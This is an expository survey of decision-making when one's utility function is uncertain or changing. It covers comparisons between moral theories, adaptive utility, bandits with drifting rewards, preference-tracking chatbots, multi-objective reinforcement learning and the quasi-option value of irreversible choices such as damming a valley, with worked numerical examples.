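Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer equal variance because they want equally probable theories to have "equal say" in decisions. A theory that scores all options the same has no influence on what to do. *Moral Uncertainty* suggests starting every theory from such a flat scoring and letting each move the same distance away from it. If each option is an axis, a theory's scores are the coordinates of a point. The straight-line distance from that point to the nearest flat scoring is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, which is the square root of their variance, so theories at the same distance have equal variance.

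Sophie's absolutist theory has a high variance relative to its range, because it places nearly all acts near one end or the other. The utilitarian theory places most acts close together and only a few near the limits. Equalising the variance therefore shrinks the absolutist range relative to the utilitarian one and gives the lives of her family more weight.

Equal variance still depends on which options go into the calculation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that any method of this statistical kind can give circular advice if applied separately to each decision. Suppose three possible clients are equally likely. One ranks steak above salad above soup, another salad above soup above steak, and the third soup above steak above salad. When only two dishes are on offer, equal range and equal variance both make the utility gap between them the same size for every client, so the adviser follows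 the majority and picks steak over salad, salad over soup, and soup over steak.

Their remedy is to scale each theory once, over all the options a decision-maker might ever face, weighted by how likely she thought them before she had any evidence. Adding tripe to tonight's menu would then not change the scaling, because the calculation already included it. A decision could also matter more on one theory than on another, as lying matters more on a Kantian theory than on a utilitarian one. But few people could say where a plate of steak falls among all possible options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this difficulty because they want to define the right choice, not to provide a method for finding it.

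The appeal to fairness also has problems. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objected to Lockhart that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. MacAskill and colleagues agree, and defend equal say only when there is no fact about how two theories compare. There may well be such a fact about a dinner guest's two possible tastes, since some people care more about food than others. And the client has only one of the two tastes, so the adviser wrongs nobody by giving less influence to the one the client turns out not to have.

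*Moral Uncertainty* presents variance as the best way to give theories equal say. However, the blog post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, whose author worked on these methods with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, calls the search a failure in one sense, because no scale was clearly best. It also reports that if a method of this kind respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one function dictate every choice, irrelevant options can affect its results. Such a method can't be immune to lying either, which matters if the adviser learns about tastes by asking.

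#### Substantive comparison

If the adviser uses waiting times, the advice is the same whether or not tripe is on the menu, and the adviser can account for one possible client caring more than the other. But this method depends entirely on the assumption that both mind waiting equally. If the salad lover is more patient, the adviser will overestimate how much he cares based on his 40 minutes.

Comparisons between moral theories often fail because different shared judgements give different scales. MacAskill and colleagues use the example of two patients, Annie and Betty, who will each live nine more years if they get a drug. *Utilitarianism* counts all gains in wellbeing equally, while *prioritarianism* gives more weight to gains for people who have had less. Both theories imply that saving both patients is twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving one more patient looks like a natural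 shared unit. A prioritarian theory could, for example, value a life at the square root of its length in years.

If the patients are 16, saving one adds 25 − 16 = 9 utilitarian units and √25 − √16 = 1 prioritarian unit, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. If they are 64, saving one adds the same 9 utilitarian units but only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, prioritarian units, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian ones. An adviser who used the shared judgement for both pairs of patients would contradict herself, because she would be converting between the same units at two different rates.

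A natural way of comparing theories can have consequences that are hard to accept. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine someone who is almost certain of utilitarianism but gives a probability of 0.0001% to a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If the two theories agree about the value of a life and differ only about lying, as seems natural to assume, she should not lie even to save billions of people. This is the same problem as the salad lover's multiplier, with a vastly larger number in place of ten. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take this result as a reason to rescale theories when making decisions, even when there may be a fact about how the theories compare.

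### One person at two times

Pettigrew asks whether one person's utility functions at different times are easier to compare. His main example is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or take a job as a conservation officer. She now gives the police job a utility of 3 and the conservation job 5. Police training would make her value conformity more, and she would then give the police job 10 and the conservation job 1. Working in conservation would not change her tastes.

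If Aneri's present and later selves count equally (whether they should is a separate question), police work averages (3 + 10)/2 = 6.5 and conservation averages 5. Halving all the later police officer's numbers doesn't change that officer's preferences, but it lowers the average for police work to (3 + 5)/2 = 4, so Aneri should then choose conservation.

The zero point now matters too, because subtracting 4 from every number in the later police officer's function leaves the gaps between her outcomes unchanged but lowers police work to (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5, again below conservation. The client's booking didn't affect which taste he had, so shifting one function raised or lowered both restaurants together. But Aneri's police self exists only if she joins the police, so shifting that self's function affects only one of her options. So when a choice influences tastes, a common scale must fix the zero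 as well as the unit.

Pettigrew holds that utilities measure something real, the strength of a person's desires, which shows in her hopes, her disappointments and the risks she takes. On this view, there is a fact about how two selves' utilities compare, but Aneri still has to find it. The economist John Harsanyi suggested comparing different people's utilities by imagining oneself in each person's place and ranking, for instance, being Ben with one outcome against being Camille with another. Pettigrew thinks this may be easier on average with one's own future self, but doubts that it works for the biggest changes, such as becoming a parent.

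Another approach, which Jacob Ross proposed for moral theories, is to find two outcomes that each have the same value under both functions and use them to set a common scale. Aneri might try chocolate and vanilla ice cream, since police training presumably won't affect how much she likes either. But a complete outcome combines an ice cream with a career, and her new view of the career changes the value of every such combination. Leaving the career unmentioned doesn't help, because a police officer who thinks about eating chocolate ice cream knows that she will eat it as a police officer. At most, the gap in value between chocolate and vanilla within a single career stays the same, which fixes the scale's unit but not its zero.

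Pettigrew's own solution is to compare differences in utility across time. Aneri might judge that the value she places on the police career with chocolate ice cream has risen by exactly the amount by which she used to prefer chocolate to vanilla in that career. Two such judgements about different outcomes fix both the unit and the zero.

He thinks this is reasonable to ask of her because she never has to say how strong a desire is in absolute terms. It seems most reasonable to ask of someone looking back, who can remember the old taste and feel the new one. Aneri has to predict the comparison before she has the new taste. The adviser's comparison is even harder, because nobody has ever been both of her possible clients.

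### Doing without a scale

The adviser could avoid the problem by acting only on the most probable utility function. She would then book the steakhouse for the first client, whatever multiplier anyone applied to the salad lover's numbers. But under this rule, her choice can depend on how finely she divides tastes. Suppose the second client, who loves steak with probability 0.6, is equally likely to want it rare or well done. If she counts these as two utility functions with probability 0.3 each, the salad lover's is the most probable at 0.4, so she orders salad even though the chance that he wants steak is still 0.6.

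The rule also ignores every theory except the most probable one. MacAskill and colleagues consider three theories with probabilities of 35%, 34% and 31%. From best to worst, the first ranks three options A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, B, A. Following the most probable theory means choosing A, which the other two theories rank last.

They recommend the *Borda rule* when theories supply only rankings. An option's score on each theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, and we average these scores, weighted by the theories' probabilities. In their example, B wins because no theory ranks it last. The rule needs no common unit, but it ignores how much better one option is than another. They show this with two equally probable theories. A, B and C are worth 10, 9 and 0 on the first, and 0, 90 and 100 on the second. The three options tie under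 the Borda rule, although B is close to the best on both theories.

Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that the Borda rule seems to assign sizes to the differences between options, even for theories that only rank them. The rule does treat each step in a ranking as equally large, so an irrelevant option can again change the result by adding a step. When the restaurant adds tripe to the second client's menu, steak's lead over salad under the Borda rule becomes a tie.

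A more cautious adviser could act only on preferences shared by all the possible utility functions. For the second client, she could rule out tripe, since both the steak lover and the salad lover prefer salad to it. But she could not choose between steak and salad, and if failing to book means the client goes hungry, having no advice is bad for the client too.

These drawbacks are hard to avoid. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, discusses a theorem of Harsanyi's. Applied here, it implies that an adviser who satisfies the axioms of expected utility and follows any preference that all the possible utility functions share must rank options by some weighted sum of those functions. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and choosing them amounts to choosing a scale. Using only the most probable function means giving every other function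 a weight of zero. The cautious adviser avoids choosing weights only by leaving some options unranked.

Unanimity is more useful when the adviser can keep the client's options open. A restaurant that serves both dishes equally well is at least as good as either specialist under both of the first client's possible utility functions, so the adviser can book it without a scale for comparing the two functions. But she cannot say how much the flexibility is worth, because that depends on k, the multiplier on the salad lover's utilities. The restaurant with both dishes beats the better specialist by the smaller of 0.9 and 0.1k, which is 0.1 when k is 1 and 0.9 when k is 10.

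The value of k can change the decision when the flexible option has a drawback. Suppose a meal the client wants is again worth only 0.8 as much at the restaurant with both dishes as at a specialist. When k is 1, the steakhouse scores 0.9 and the restaurant with both dishes scores 0.8, so the steakhouse is better. When k is 10, the restaurant with both dishes is better. It scores 0.8 × 1.9 = 1.52, while the better specialist is now the salad bar, with a score of 1.0.

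## Learning what one likes while one's tastes change

Someone who buys her own lunch every day can find out what she likes by eating it, whereas the adviser in the previous section had to book one dinner for a client she couldn't reach. In 1975, the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot published a theory of such repeated choices, which they called *adaptive utility*. In *Adaptive Utility* (1987), they point out that decision theory normally lets an agent revise her probabilities in light of new information, but not her utilities. Their agent starts with probabilities over the utility functions she might have. She consumes something, notices how satisfying it was, and updates those probabilities as she would any others.

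### Trying things as an investment

*Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding, 2008) gives the example of a shopper who can buy an apple or a banana for lunch. She has eaten many apples but never a banana. She can look at the banana, smell it and ask her friends about it, but she can't taste it before she pays.

Some invented numbers show how she should choose. An apple scores 6. With probability p she will love bananas, which then score 10, and otherwise she will dislike them and they score 0. One banana is enough to tell her which. If she is buying a single lunch, the banana has an expected score of 10p, so she should buy it only if p is above 0.6. If she will buy n lunches, she can try a banana on the first day and then eat whichever fruit she prefers. This beats eating apples throughout if

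$$10p+(n-1)\big[10p+6(1-p)\big]>6n,\qquad\text{that is, if}\quad p>\frac{3}{2n+3}$$

The threshold falls to 0.43 for two lunches, 0.23 for five and 0.13 for ten. Good's theorem covers information that can be had without sacrifice, but this shopper has to try a lunch she will probably regret. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe such trials as an investment whose return is information, and note that someone who invests more in the early periods learns her utility function sooner.

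Houlding says that for a single choice, the theory gives the same advice as the classical one. Picking an option that looks worse today can be worthwhile only in a series of choices. There is some evidence that people do this. In a study Houlding describes, Erdem and Keane analysed three years of detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. A model in which shoppers try unfamiliar brands partly to learn about them fitted the purchases slightly better than one in which they always buy what seems best at the time.

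Houlding contributes mainly to the foundations. He argues that an agent who is unsure of her utility function and accepts a traditional set of axioms should maximise expected expected utility, the average that the adviser used. She must first put her possible utility functions on a common scale. Houlding sets the scale with the same kind of gamble between best and worst that was used to measure the client's utilities, but each prize is now an outcome paired with a taste state, such as eating a banana as a banana lover.

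Such gambles usually have to be imaginary, since nobody can offer another person a 60% chance of being a banana lover. But choosing an untried banana is a real gamble of this kind. If the shopper likes apples equally in both taste states, the value of p at which she is indifferent between the two fruits for a single lunch gives the apple's place on the scale. The adviser could not use this method because she could not observe choices her client made while unsure of his tastes.

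### Learning a taste or acquiring a new one

Cyert and DeGroot hoped that adaptive utility would also explain some puzzling behaviour. One case is the Allais paradox, a set of choices between lotteries that fits no fixed utility function. Another is fashion, where people abandon products that seem no worse than the new ones. Houlding accepts their theory as advice but rejects both explanations. Learning could account for the Allais paradox only if people discovered their preferences just by being offered the lotteries. He thinks fads more probably come from actual changes in taste.

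If the shopper stopped buying bananas because she learned that she dislikes them, she need never buy another, but if she stopped because her taste changed, it may change back, and she may want to try them again.

To see how learning works when tastes drift, suppose that her liking for bananas, m, follows a *random walk*, which means that it moves up or down by a random amount each day. The daily steps have a variance of 0.01, so a typical step is 0.1. The satisfaction y that she notices also depends on her mood and on the ripeness of the fruit, which add noise with a variance of 1:

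$$m_{t+1}=m_t+w_t,\qquad y_t=m_t+e_t,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(w)=0.01,\quad \mathrm{Var}(e)=1$$

Let P be the variance of her uncertainty about m just before lunch. If all the uncertainties follow the normal bell curve, Bayes's rule tells her to move her estimate towards the satisfaction she has just noticed by a fraction K = P/(P + 1) of the gap between the two. Her remaining variance is then also P/(P + 1). Overnight her taste takes another step, which adds 0.01. The variance stops changing when the overnight gain equals what she removes at lunch:

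$$P=\frac{P}{P+1}+0.01\;\Rightarrow\;P^2-0.01P-0.01=0\;\Rightarrow\;P=\frac{0.01+\sqrt{0.0401}}{2}\approx0.105$$

The corresponding weight K is 0.105/1.105, or about 0.095, and she should give each new banana that weight however many she eats. The next table compares her with someone whose taste is fixed. Both start with a variance of 1.

| Banana | Fixed taste: variance before eating | Fixed taste: weight on this banana | Drifting taste: variance before eating | Drifting taste: weight on this banana |
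|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2nd | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 5th | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 10th | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 20th | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 100th | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.095 |

Someone with a fixed taste and someone with a changing taste learn in nearly the same way over the first few bananas. After that, the person with the fixed taste keeps learning until new bananas hardly change her estimate, while the person with the changing taste keeps giving old bananas less weight as she eats new ones. For the second person, each banana's influence on the estimate halves after about seven more.

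Treating a drifting taste as fixed leads to overconfidence. If she gave her last 100 bananas equal weight, she would believe her estimate had a variance of 0.01. The true variance would be about 0.35, because so much of her evidence would describe a taste she no longer has. Averaging only the last 17 bananas would reduce the variance to 0.12, close to the correct method's 0.105, which is the lowest possible.

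To choose the right weight, she needs to know how fast her taste drifts, which she can estimate from her own record. If her taste were fixed, the difference in satisfaction between any two bananas would have a variance of 2, all of it from noise. With drift, the variance is 2.01 for bananas a day apart but 3 for bananas a hundred days apart. She therefore needs a long record in which she rated her satisfaction on the same scale throughout. If her standards rose as she ate better food, she could mistake that for a change in taste.

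### Going back to a rejected option

Suppose that after eating a banana every day for a long time, she decides she likes bananas 1 point less than apples and gives them up. Her variance is 0.095 just after the last banana and grows by 0.01 a day, so after about 90 days she is as unsure as she was before she first tried one.

Her best estimate doesn't change, because the steps are as likely to go up as down, but the chance that it is wrong rises. For simplicity, the table below assumes that her liking for apples is fixed and known. The fourth column shows her expected gain at each later lunch from trying one more banana and then switching for good if bananas are ahead in her new estimate. She loses 1 point on average at the lunch where she tries the banana.

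| Days since the last banana | Variance | Chance that she now prefers bananas | Gain per later lunch from one more try | Later lunches needed to repay the try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 1% | practically 0 | more than she will ever eat |
| 50 | 0.60 | 10% | 0.003 | about 350 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 17% | 0.033 | about 30 |
| 200 | 2.10 | 24% | 0.133 | about 8 |

She should therefore avoid bananas for a few months and then try one again. If her taste were fixed, the variance would stay at 0.095 and a retest would never be worthwhile. The random walk overstates the growth in her uncertainty over long periods, because it lets her taste drift without limit. If her taste tended to return to its average, her uncertainty would level off, as it did for the diner whose appetite switched between steak and salad.

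Many people don't retest in this way. Houlding describes a rule proposed by Witsenhausen, called *assumed permanence*, under which an agent acts as if her present tastes will last and reconsiders at each new decision. Its great practical advantage is that she needs no model of how her tastes will change. Houlding worries that she may make early commitments that are hard to reverse. Another drawback, shown in the table, is that the apple looks better every day, so she never finds out that she has come to like bananas.

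All these calculations assume that she learns about her taste by eating a banana, without changing it. But people often come to like olives by eating them, so a second try is partly a way of acquiring the taste, which violates the condition of no influence.

### What drift costs over many choices

Statisticians and computer scientists study repeated choices among options of unknown reward as *bandit problems*, named after the slot machine. They measure a method by its *regret*, how much less reward it collects than it would have by always picking the option that was best at the time. If there are K options with fixed average rewards between 0 and 1, a good method's regret over T rounds grows roughly as √(KT), so its regret per round shrinks towards zero.

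When rewards drift, regret depends on how much they drift. *Stochastic multi-armed-bandit problem with non-stationary rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) limits the drift with a *variation budget* V, which caps the total change in the average rewards over all T rounds. The changes may come at any time and in any pattern within that limit.

A rough calculation shows how V affects regret. Suppose the agent throws away her evidence every L rounds and starts again. Each block of L rounds costs her about √(KL) in learning, and there are T/L blocks. Within a block, her evidence can be out of date by as much as the rewards have changed since the block began, which costs at most about LV in total. Ignoring constants,

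$$\text{regret}\approx\frac{T}{L}\sqrt{KL}+LV$$

Short blocks make the first term large, and long blocks the second. The two are equal when L is (T√K/V)^(2/3), and the regret is then of the order of

$$(KV)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

With two options, 10,000 rounds and V = 1, this is about 585, compared with about 141 for fixed rewards. With a million rounds and the same V, the figures are about 12,600 and 1,400. The loss per round still shrinks, but more slowly than with fixed rewards. If instead the rewards drift at a steady rate of v per round, V grows in proportion to T, and the loss per round settles at about (Kv)^(1/3). This lasting loss is the bandit counterpart of the weight that never falls below 0.095.

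The same amount of change does less harm if it comes all at once and the agent notices. If rewards jump at S moments and she restarts her learning each time, her regret is on the order of √((S + 1)KT), or 200 for a single jump in the first example. When tastes sometimes jump, a big surprise is evidence of a jump, and the agent should then give more weight to what she has just experienced. In the random-walk model, by contrast, she gives a surprising banana the same weight as any other.

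### Forgetting only what has changed

A chatbot service that chooses between several possible answers to each question faces a bandit problem, because it gets a rating only for the answer it shows. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes a method for users whose preferences change. It builds on NeuralUCB, in which a small neural network predicts the user's rating of each answer. NeuralUCB also records how much evidence it has about each combination of user and answer features, and adds a bonus to the predicted rating of answers it has little evidence about. Each new rating shrinks the bonus for similar answers, and the bonus never grows again, so NeuralUCB treats every taste as fixed.

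The usual remedies for changing tastes are to discard old ratings, discount them, or restart, but these also throw away evidence that is still good. In Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy's example, a user who used to want short answers now wants long ones, but her taste in formality has not changed. Uniform forgetting makes the system relearn her taste in formality too. PEARL instead restores uncertainty only when a rating differs from its prediction by more than its recent average error for that user, and only about the combination of features in the rated answer. It also multiplies each user's exploration bonus by that average error, so it experiments little on users it predicts well.

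They tested this on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. They kept the 5,011 exchanges that had four answers and a clear spread of ratings, and trained the network on half of each user's ratings. To simulate a change of taste, they then reversed some users' ratings, so that their favourite answers became their least favourite. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 after ten passes through the remaining data, averaged over 20 runs. Always picking the best answer would have scored 0.875.

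| Share of users inverted | PEARL | PEARL without selective forgetting | Always the highest predicted rating | Network never updated | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

Whether a network keeps learning at all matters most. When the tastes of three quarters of the users were inverted, a network that had stopped learning did worse than chance. When half were inverted, PEARL also beat the uniform methods. The best version that discarded old ratings scored 0.560, the best that discounted them scored 0.614, and the best that restarted scored 0.621. When nobody's taste changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and picking the highest predicted rating scored 0.684, a difference that could be due to chance.

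These results support the method less strongly than the table suggests. The ten passes repeated the same exchanges, whereas a real user has each experience once. After one pass, PEARL was well ahead when 75% of users had their ratings inverted, but had no significant lead at 50% and was behind at 25%. Inverting a user's ratings also reverses all her preferences at once. The test therefore shows that PEARL can cope when some users change and others don't, but not that it can preserve one user's preference for formality while relearning how long she wants answers to be.

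Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also tested a gentler change, in which 75% of users moved to the inverted ratings over three passes and stayed there. PEARL finished at 0.641, the version without selective forgetting at 0.639, and the simplest method at 0.605, so nearly all of PEARL's lead over the simplest method came from experimenting more on badly predicted users. They did not test drift that never stops, which they consider unrealistic because they think preferences settle after a transition. If they are right, the random walk is a poor model of these users, and the need to keep retesting would fade.

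### Preparing for every likely taste

An agent can also prepare for a change of taste. In *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error to do a task with several scores, such as a robot's speed and energy use. The user's utility function is a set of weights on these scores. The program can find a *coverage set*, which contains a best policy for every set of weights the user might have. If the weights change, the program switches to another policy in the coverage set without learning the task again.

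Five invented lunch plans, scored for taste and health, show which policies such a set needs.

| Plan | Taste | Health | Best when the weight on taste is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burger | 10 | 0 | above 0.7 |
| Curry | 7 | 7 | between 0.3 and 0.7 |
| Salad | 0 | 10 | below 0.3 |
| Pasta | 8 | 4 | never |
| Soup | 4 | 5 | never |

Soup is worse than curry on both scores. Pasta tastes better than curry, but whenever taste has enough weight to put pasta ahead of curry, the burger is better still. Three plans are therefore enough to include the best one for any weighting. If the weight on taste is equally likely to be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the eater knows it by lunchtime, having all three plans available gives an expected score of 8.1, compared with 7 for curry alone. Kreps used the same calculation for menus, with dishes in place of policies.

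The set protects her only against changes in how she weighs taste and health. If she starts to care about how far her food has travelled, the best plan may be one she never prepared. Covering many scores is also laborious, because in steps of 0.1 there are 11 ways to divide the weight between two scores but 43,758 among nine. Programmers usually avoid storing separate policies by training one network that takes the weights as an input, but someone still has to supply the right weights.

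*BECON* (Bui and Huynh, 2026) studies what to do when the supplied weights are unreliable. Its program controls simulated robots and the heating and cooling of a simulated office building, and has to keep its energy cost under a limit. The true weights and the true limit drift over time, and the program can't observe them directly. It receives noisy weights and a delayed limit, and blends these with its own estimates from the last few steps. It relies more on the values it receives when its own estimates are more uncertain.

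How many past steps should it use? Bui and Huynh prove, assuming that the history is informative enough, that with L steps and a drift rate of ρ the average error in the estimated weights is at most

$$\frac{A}{\sqrt{L}}+\frac{(L+1)\,\rho}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where A measures how noisy the evidence is. The first term falls as L grows, and the second rises because old steps describe old weights. The best L is proportional to (A/ρ)^(2/3), and the smallest error to the cube root of ρ, the same power as in the loss per round of the drifting bandit. Both results allow for steady movement in one direction. In a random walk, the steps partly cancel out, so the error is roughly proportional to the square root of the step size, and falls faster as drift slows.

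In Bui and Huynh's drift tests, the true weights moved a quarter of the way towards a randomly drawn target every 50 steps. BECON had a higher average score than three earlier methods in all eight tasks. Its lead was large for a humanoid robot, at 4.45 against 3.37 for the next best method, and tiny for the building, at 7.08 against 7.03. Bui and Huynh give no margins of error for these scores. They report that BECON never broke the cost limit, but the earlier methods almost never did either, so the limit was too loose to separate them.

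A history of four steps gave the best average score in all three tasks where different lengths were tried. On one four-legged robot, the score was 7.33 with no history, 8.60 with four steps and 7.94 with sixteen, as one would expect from the theorem. But on another robot, the score fell from 6.98 with four steps to 4.16 with eight, then rose to 5.92 with sixteen.

It is less clear what the program learns about preferences from its history. As Bui and Huynh define the problem, a robot's speed and energy use depend on what it does, not on how the user weighs them, so only the earlier noisy signals carry information about the true weights. The program smooths the announced weights, much as the shopper smooths her ratings of bananas, but it never observes whether anyone is satisfied. Its own estimates of the weights helped only when their influence was limited. On the robot with the erratic scores,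 the program scored 5.31 when it ignored its estimates, 6.94 when they could count for up to a quarter of the blend, and 1.66 when they could replace the announced weights entirely.

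## Whether to dam a valley that later generations may value

A government that dams a valley can't restore it after flooding it, whereas the shopper who gave up bananas can try one again whenever she likes. People not yet born may care about the valley much more or much less than people do today, and the government has to decide before anyone can ask them.

Governments often judge projects like dams by *cost-benefit analysis*, which compares a project's expected gains and losses. In the 1960s and 1970s, several economists argued that the usual calculations left out a benefit of not building.

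### Keeping what one may never use

Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, considered services such as national parks, hospitals and city transit. Most people use them rarely and can't predict when they will need them, and reopening one after it has closed is costly or impossible. Someone who has never visited a park may still be willing to pay a little to keep it open in case he ever wants to go. The park can't collect this money through entry fees, because he doesn't visit. A park that loses money may therefore be worth keeping open, and Weisbrod argued that a subsidy or public ownership could be justified.

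Economists came to call this extra benefit *option value*. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describes it as value beyond the expected value of consuming the good. It needn't involve any doubt about tastes. *Resource allocation with probabilistic individual preferences* points out that a person may know his tastes perfectly well and still be unable to predict his demand for firefighters, because he doesn't know whether his house will catch fire.

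Many economists after Weisbrod treated option value as an insurance premium, which only people who dislike risk would pay. Two papers published in 1974 identified a different benefit, which matters even to a planner who is indifferent to risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, began with the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage treated uncertain quantities as certain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that a planner who replaces each uncertain benefit with its average will choose the irreversible act too often, and he called this the *irreversibility effect*. It arises because a planner who leaves the forest standing can still respond to what she learns later, and a calculation based on averages omits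 the extra value this gives the reversible act. Arrow and Fisher called that extra value *quasi-option value*.

### The valley in two periods

An invented example shows how large this value can be. A dam would yield 10 in each of two periods. The undammed valley yields 8 in the first period. In the second, it will yield 20 if people treasure it (probability 0.4) and 2 if they don't. The planner can build the dam in either period but can't remove it.

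If she builds now, the total is 10 + 10 = 20. Suppose she leaves the valley alone and learns nothing more before the second period. The valley's expected value in that period is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 2 = 9.2. This is less than the dam's 10, so she builds in the second period, and the total is 8 + 10 = 18, which is 2 less than if she builds now.

If she will know the later generation's taste before the second choice, she can keep the valley if people treasure it and build if they don't. Leaving it alone now is then worth

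$$8+0.4\times20+0.6\times10=22$$

The quasi-option value is 22 − 18 = 4. Including it reverses the decision, because leaving the valley alone is now worth 2 more than building. Leaving the valley undammed keeps both options open, like choosing the restaurant that serves both dishes over the steakhouse.

The quasi-option value can still be too small to justify waiting. If the dam yielded 13 in the first period, building now would be worth 23 and the planner should build. She should also build if she expects to learn too little. Suppose she will learn only from an opinion survey, which identifies the later taste correctly with probability q, whichever taste it is. The quasi-option value is then 8.8q − 4.8, or zero if q is below about 0.55. Waiting gives up 2, so it is worthwhile only if the survey is right more than 77% of the time.

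### A value of information with a condition attached

Quasi-option value comes entirely from learning, but Fisher and Hanemann (1989) show in *Option Value* that it can differ from the value of information. The value of information is how much better the best plan is with learning than without it. Quasi-option value is how much better leaving the valley alone is with learning than without it, even if building at once would have been better without learning. It is the value of information on condition that the planner doesn't build now.

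The next table varies the probability that later people treasure the valley and keeps the other numbers the same.

| Chance that later people treasure the valley | Build now | Leave it, learn nothing | Leave it, then learn | Quasi-option value | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 18 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 18 | 21 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 18 | 22 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 19 | 23 | 4 | 3 |
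| 0.7 | 20 | 22.6 | 25 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

In the first row, she should build now whether or not she will learn anything, so information is worth nothing to her. If she left the valley alone, it would be worth 1. In the next three rows, the prospect of learning changes her decision from building to waiting. Information is worth less than the quasi-option value in these rows because, without the prospect of learning, she would build now and score 20. In the last row, she would leave the valley alone anyway, so the two values are equal.

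Fisher and Hanemann prove that quasi-option value is never negative and never smaller than the value of information. The first result follows from the same inequality as Good's theorem. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the Concept of Option Value*, notes that some conclusions about quasi-option value need changing when the planner can choose any level of development between none and all.

The financial theory of investment has its own option value, the gain from being able to wait over having to decide now or never. For the valley, this is 22 − 20 = 2. *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann option values equivalent?* (2004) shows when the financial and environmental versions agree.

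A government would need the environmental version to correct a developer who ignored the prospect of learning. Such a developer compares 20 with 18 and builds. With a charge of 4 for building now, he would compare 16 with 18 and wait. Setting the charge equal to each row's quasi-option value would give the right answer in every row of the table.

#### A wild relative of maize

Fisher and Hanemann estimate quasi-option value for a partly hypothetical case. In 1977, searchers in the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico found a wild relative of maize that grows back every year. If breeders could transfer this trait to ordinary maize, they might make the crop cheaper to grow. Developing the land before anyone had found the plant would have destroyed this possibility.

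They assume a 25% chance that preserving the land brings any benefit of this kind, and a 90% chance that developing it does. The expected future benefit is $0.763 billion from preservation and $3.111 billion from development. The government may still do better to preserve the land now, because it can develop it later. The quasi-option value is $0.328 billion, so the government should develop now only if development beats preservation by more than that amount in the first period alone.

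Most of these numbers are hypothetical. Fisher and Hanemann suggest that one could also ask a planner how much she would pay for the information, assuming she doesn't develop now. For the valley, she should answer 4. They warn that the most she would pay for it may be less than the least she would accept to go without it, as often happens in surveys about environmental goods.

Their model assumes that what the planner learns does not depend on whether she develops. This is reasonable for the wild maize, because researchers discover its properties by studying it, not by clearing its habitat. But if a small first dam were the only way to find out how people felt about larger ones, building it could be worthwhile for the information.

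### When more information does not favour caution

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, shows that a planner who expects to learn more should not always keep more options open, although the valley seems to illustrate a general rule that they should. His agent makes a first choice x, receives a message about the state of the world, and then makes a second choice y. He calls one source of messages more informative than another if everybody would do at least as well using it as using the other, whatever their decision problem.

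Let ξ be the agent's probabilities for the states z after the message, and let C(x) be the choices that x has left open. The best she can then expect is

$$J(x,\xi)=\max_{y\in C(x)}\sum_{z}\xi(z)\,U(x,y,z)$$

Before the message arrives, she doesn't know what ξ will be. A more informative source spreads the possible values of ξ further apart but leaves their average the same. Her first choice depends on how this affects the value of a little more x. If that marginal value is a convex function of ξ (it curves upwards), the spread raises the average marginal value, and she should choose more x. If the function is concave (it curves downwards), she should choose less. If it is neither, more information can move her choice in either direction.

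In Epstein's example of farms and highways, a planner decides how much farmland to pave now and may pave more later. Keeping one more acre is useful later only if she will still want to farm it, since she can pave it otherwise. If she knows that farming the acre later will be worth 1 less than paving it, the right to keep farming is worth nothing. If instead she will learn that farming is worth either 3 more or 5 less, with equal probability, the average is still −1 but the right is worth 1.5. Better information can therefore only increase how much farmland she keeps today. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer who can order machines cheaply now or at a higher price later should order fewer now if he expects to learn more about his prices in between.

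Saving is different. It keeps a person's options open, because she can't spend the same money twice. In Epstein's model, a saver consumes in three periods and, before the second, receives information about how well her last investment will do. Whether the prospect of this information makes her save more in the first period depends on her *relative risk aversion*, which in this model also measures how strongly she prefers to consume similar amounts in each period. The table gives an invented case in which the last investment is equally likely to quadruple or to shrink to a quarter, with no earlier interest and no discounting.

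| Relative risk aversion | Share saved in the first period, no information | Share saved, perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.9% | 73.8% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 70.3% |

Information has two opposite effects on how much she saves. It makes savings more useful, because she can invest them better, but it also improves her prospects, so she has less need to save. The second effect is stronger when relative risk aversion is above 1, and the two cancel when it equals 1. Epstein finds a similar ambiguity for a firm that must buy machines before it hires workers.

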